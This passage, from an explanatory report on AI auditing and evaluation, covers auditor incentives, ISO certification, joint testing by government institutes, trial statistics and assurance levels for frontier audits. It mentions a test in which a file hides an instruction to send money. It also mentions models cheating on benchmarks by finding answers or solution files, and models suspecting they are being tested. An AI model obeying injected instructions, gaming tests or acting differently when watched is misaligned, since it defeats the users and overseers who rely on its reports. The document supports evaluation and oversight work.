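The other main objection is that the client chooses and pays the auditor, who might lose business by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a remedy, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Certain highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit with pollution readings, and they hired the auditors themselves.

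The two-year trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system that required them to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random sample of readings without warning, with a 20% chance of a repeat visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

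Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The result held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the improvement did not come simply from having better auditors. Plants also reduced their pollution under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and those with the highest readings made most of the reductions.

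The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

The conflict of interest carries over to AI fairly directly. Duflo and colleagues include certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, among the markets in which firms choose and pay their auditors, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification works the same way. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from selling AI or risk management consulting to the clients they certify, and from doing their internal audits. That removes one incentive to be lenient, but the client still pays for the audit. Accreditation should also help, but Gujarat had safeguards on paper too. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm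 could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Audits in Gujarat often cost less than proper readings would have, which suggests that some auditors skipped some of them. It would be rash to assume that AI certifiers do the same.

The Gujarat reforms would also be harder to apply to the chatbot firm's audit. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same place, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. Anyone rechecking the chatbot firm's audit would have to reread the records and judge whether its risk process was adequate, and two honest auditors might disagree. Paying auditors independently could make them more willing to report a badly run process, but it would not uncover the 12% of wrong answers, because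 the audit does not measure them. The reforms would be more useful if certifiers also had to test a random sample of real conversations, which a second team could then recheck.

### Getting more out of the audit

Surve and colleagues published CEDAR-42001 in June 2026 to make the audit more informative about AI systems that act in the physical world, such as vehicles and robots. They broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor records the evidence, and software applies fixed rules to classify the result as conforming, an opportunity for improvement, a minor failure or a major failure. Questions without enough evidence stay unassessed.

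The assessor then makes a diagnosis, identifying which part of the system the evidence concerns, such as its sensors, decision-making or human supervisors. The assessor also scores how well the organisation carries out the practice, including whether it monitors the results and improves on them. The software compares these scores with a target, which is higher where a failure could do more harm, and recommends what to do next.

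Surve and colleagues tried this on an invented robot company, Meridian Robotics. It conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, but only 49 of those 143 answers (34%) reached their "high assurance" category. Under other reasonable definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. One weakness, similar to the chatbot firm's, was that nobody monitored how Meridian's AI models performed in use. These figures don't show how common such gaps are in real companies, because the researchers wrote the evidence themselves. Meridian also had seven major failures, which a real certifier would expect it to correct before issuing a certificate.

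They then applied the method to public records of the Cruise crash. They could assess only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those came out as failures, which is unsurprising because crash reports concentrate on what went wrong. The diagnosis of each failure is more useful than the number of failures. An ordinary audit result would give Cruise's incomplete communication and the car's attempt to pull over the same severity, since both count as major failures. CEDAR-42001 attributes the incomplete communication to the company's governance and the attempt to pull over to the car's decision-making, and recommends different action for each.

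This does not show that the method would have prevented the crash, or even detected the problems beforehand, because Surve and colleagues knew what had happened and used the same records to score the case and to interpret it. They also have not shown that different assessors would give the same scores. The diagnosis is about technical parts of a system, but it still comes from audit evidence. For the chatbot firm, a similar method could flag that nobody was checking real conversations, but somebody would still have to check them to find the error rate.

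## Can institutes in different countries test AI systems in a common way?

A retailer in Tokyo can rely on a chatbot test done in London only if testers in both cities would get roughly the same result. Government institutes have been working to make test results comparable since 21 November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's mission statement describes its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not from China.

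In December 2025 the group met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", and the members now concentrate on the science of measurement. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) represents the United States. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI also takes part to reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is coordinating the Network in 2026.

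The Network publishes guidance and reports on joint tests. It does not write standards in the ISO sense or certify anyone, and evaluators do not have to follow its guidance.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

In the Network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they allowed its reasoning to be. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

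The results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, were harder to reconcile. The United States scored 82.7 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The US team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. Each score is correct for its own set-up, so there was no bug to fix. Which score is most useful to a buyer depends on how much effort the buyer will put into instructions.

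Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* in February 2025.

### Testing agents

The third exercise was the largest and covered agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Every member of the Network except the United States took part. The Network released the results for a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

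Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. The criteria for passing depended on the task. If a user asked for a fake passport, the agent had to refuse. If a user made a harmless request but a file contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, the agent had to ignore the instruction and finish the job. If an email could go to either of two people with the same name, the agent had to ask which one.

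The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These rates do not measure safe behaviour alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, noticed that agents often started a harmful task but only partly finished it because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, a risk that a single pass rate does not show.

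People at the participating institutes labelled each result, and two other language models also judged it. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one model disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks on average, and the other on about 28%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, the user wanted to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the models classified the request as harmless.

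The human annotators did not always agree either, for example on whether it is safe to send someone's personal data to their doctor without anonymising it. Some marked every difficult case as a pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark such cases as impossible to assess. Institutes using identical tasks and software could therefore still report different pass rates because their staff disagree about what counts as harmful.

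The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests for a second strand, which covered hacking. They used two openly released models and two sets of puzzles, Intercode (79 puzzles) and the harder Cybench (40), with ten attempts at each puzzle. After a common baseline run, each institute varied different settings. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which settings matter than of whether the institutes would reproduce each other's scores.

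Most settings mattered less than the testers had expected. The choice of puzzles had by far the largest effect. In one comparison, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E in their analysis but as Model F in their key findings.

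They also found that some of the tests were broken. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a download that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The scores probably understate what these two models could do, although a stronger model might have found a way around the faults.

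### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points on which its members agree. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- specify what an evaluation is for before they run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and choose settings to match
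- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- strengthen validity by reporting uncertainty and making tests resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few people would object to any of these. The three institutes could have followed all eight and still published three different scores for SQuAD2.0, although readers would have been able to see why they differed.

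Members had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing they are measuring could lead to harm. They were also unsure what to prioritise on a small budget, how flexible report templates should be, and how much to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but not on how to do so. The lack of an agreed method for testing whole systems matters a lot to the retailer, because its customers will use a chatbot with filters, stored policies and a refund button.

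UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers that members have since published on three of the questions. The French institute suggests first asking which decision a test result will inform and what result would change that decision, then running cheap tests to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as datasets on biological weapons. Singapore's paper on testing whole systems covers realistic test environments and ways of measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it.

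### The 2026 method, step by step

The Network published its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for independent evaluators who use existing tests that software can mark. Suppose the retailer hires such an evaluator to compare two language models that could power its chatbot.

The evaluator starts with the objective, which is to help the retailer choose a model. It then defines the construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. "Applies a written returns policy correctly to a customer's question" is a better construct than "good at customer service", which is too vague. The evaluator should separately test components of this ability, such as reading the policy and counting the days, so that it doesn't mistake weakness in one for weakness in another.

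It then surveys public benchmarks and reads some of their questions to check whether they measure this ability. A benchmark is of little use if both models get nearly everything right, as they might on GSM8K, or if the answers were in their training data. The number and variety of questions also matter.

The fourth step is the protocol, which sets out how the evaluator will put the questions and mark the answers. Both models must be marked in the same way, but their prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may make the other look worse than it is. If a language model does the marking, people should check a representative sample of its decisions. The Network also warns that automated marking can draw evaluators towards whatever is easy to mark. For example, software can check whether an answer contains the right refund deadline more easily than whether a shopper would understand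 the answer.

The next step is capability elicitation, in which the evaluator adjusts prompts and settings until the model performs at the level relevant to the objective, which is often its best. These adjustments can end up fitting the particular questions, so the evaluator should divide the questions into three separate sets. With 300 questions, it might use three to explore, 225 to tune the prompts, and 72 for the final score, keeping the last set unseen until the tuning is finished. These proportions follow the Network's rule of thumb, which it says evaluators can relax when they have plenty of questions.

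Evaluators start the test with small batches and keep full logs, including the model version and the company that served it. Some providers serve a compressed version that performs worse, so evaluators should compare early results with published ones. They debug throughout the test, and should read transcripts, especially of failures, and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left on the test machine.

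Much of this comes from the United States. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network follows the first two closely, takes its principles for protocols from the draft and refers readers to it at almost every step. It gives independent evaluators more advice, particularly on elicitation, where it also draws on work by UK AISI. Starting from an existing text was probably the quickest way for ten members to agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same method separately.

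The Network left out how to interpret results, so the retailer's evaluator would have a common method for producing a score but no common rule for deciding whether 94% is good enough. The Network also left out how to build new tests, red-teaming, propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), and studies of human uplift, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, a web search. Agents are excluded too, and the retailer's chatbot is an agent if it can issue refunds by itself. Members plan to work on agents next.

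### What 300 clean trials can support

If the chatbot's specification includes "never reveals another customer's address", testing alone cannot verify that requirement, because it applies to every possible conversation and a test covers only a sample.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) lists reasons why this gap is especially wide for AI. The number of combinations of components and situations grows much faster than anyone's capacity to test them. Evaluators often cannot hold the relevant conditions constant, and the training data may be unavailable or too large to review. Some requirements can't be turned into precise criteria. The retailer could replace "treats customers fairly" with "offers refunds at equal rates to different groups", which is easier to measure repeatedly but leaves out much of what people mean by fairness.

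Even for a precise requirement, the arithmetic is demanding. Suppose the chatbot leaks an address in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

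| Trials without a failure | What they support, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 72 | Failure rate below about 4% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below about 1 in 10,000 |

For a chatbot that handles a million conversations a year, "below 1%" still allows almost 10,000 leaks. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Rewording each of ten questions in thirty ways does not give 300 independent trials, because a model that handles one version will probably handle most of the others. Unlike a random sample of shoppers, people who want to steal addresses will keep trying prompts until one works. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in trials may not be representative. In *How AI systems are becoming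 harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one evaluation.

Better statistics can help with part of this. NIST has applied a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But the retailer cannot use a statistical model to learn how the chatbot handles a kind of question that nobody asked it.

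A mathematical proof avoids sampling, and proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Programmers can state that property exactly, and the code follows known rules.

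Neither condition holds for most of what people want from a large language model. Nobody has an exact definition of a helpful answer, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no one can analyse line by line. An AI's behaviour does not become provable because the AI wrote a proof about a program. The retailer could still benefit from proofs about the software around the model. If that software blocks any refund above £50 without a person's approval, a proof that the block always works would hold whatever the model wrote.

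### From test results to assurance

Testers also depend on the developer, which usually controls access to the model, the settings and the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of companies building the most capable AI. It argues that publishing more would not be enough, because some details should stay secret and outsiders need experts to interpret them. Testing one model is not enough either, because a company may run other versions internally, or its staff may bypass safeguards that seemed adequate in theory.

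They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time | Access auditors need | Evidence they gather | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Their own tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, some interviews | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
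| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeats of some company evaluations; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, staff and relevant decisions | Continuous monitoring and direct checks of all important safety claims | Sophisticated deception |
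| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Tamper-evident records and checks of the hardware itself | Ideally, no significant deception |

An evaluator following the Network's guidance could supply some of the evidence for AAL-1. At that level, an auditor might conclude that a few weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its rules before releasing the model.

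Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

An obvious objection is that higher levels take more time from auditors and the company's staff, and AAL-4 would even involve destroying hardware samples to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues would therefore reserve the higher levels for cases where a mistaken audit could do serious harm or the company has strong reasons to cut corners. That is sensible, but it leaves open who decides which cases qualify.

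Secrecy is a harder problem. Each person who can see a model's internals is another possible route for theft. Proposed remedies include showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on the company's premises, and using AI to summarise information that nobody outside may see. The public might get only a redacted report and would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose their methods, findings and access, and to receive no payment that depends on the findings. A company worried about leaks could accept the payment rule much more easily than the disclosure rule.

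There may also be too few auditors. A thorough audit needs experts in AI evaluation, security and governance, and Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent problems. They suggest accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or sell related services, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would probably gain work if the proposal were widely adopted. Accreditation could slow the growth in audits at first, because many of the people qualified to assess auditors could otherwise be doing audits themselves.
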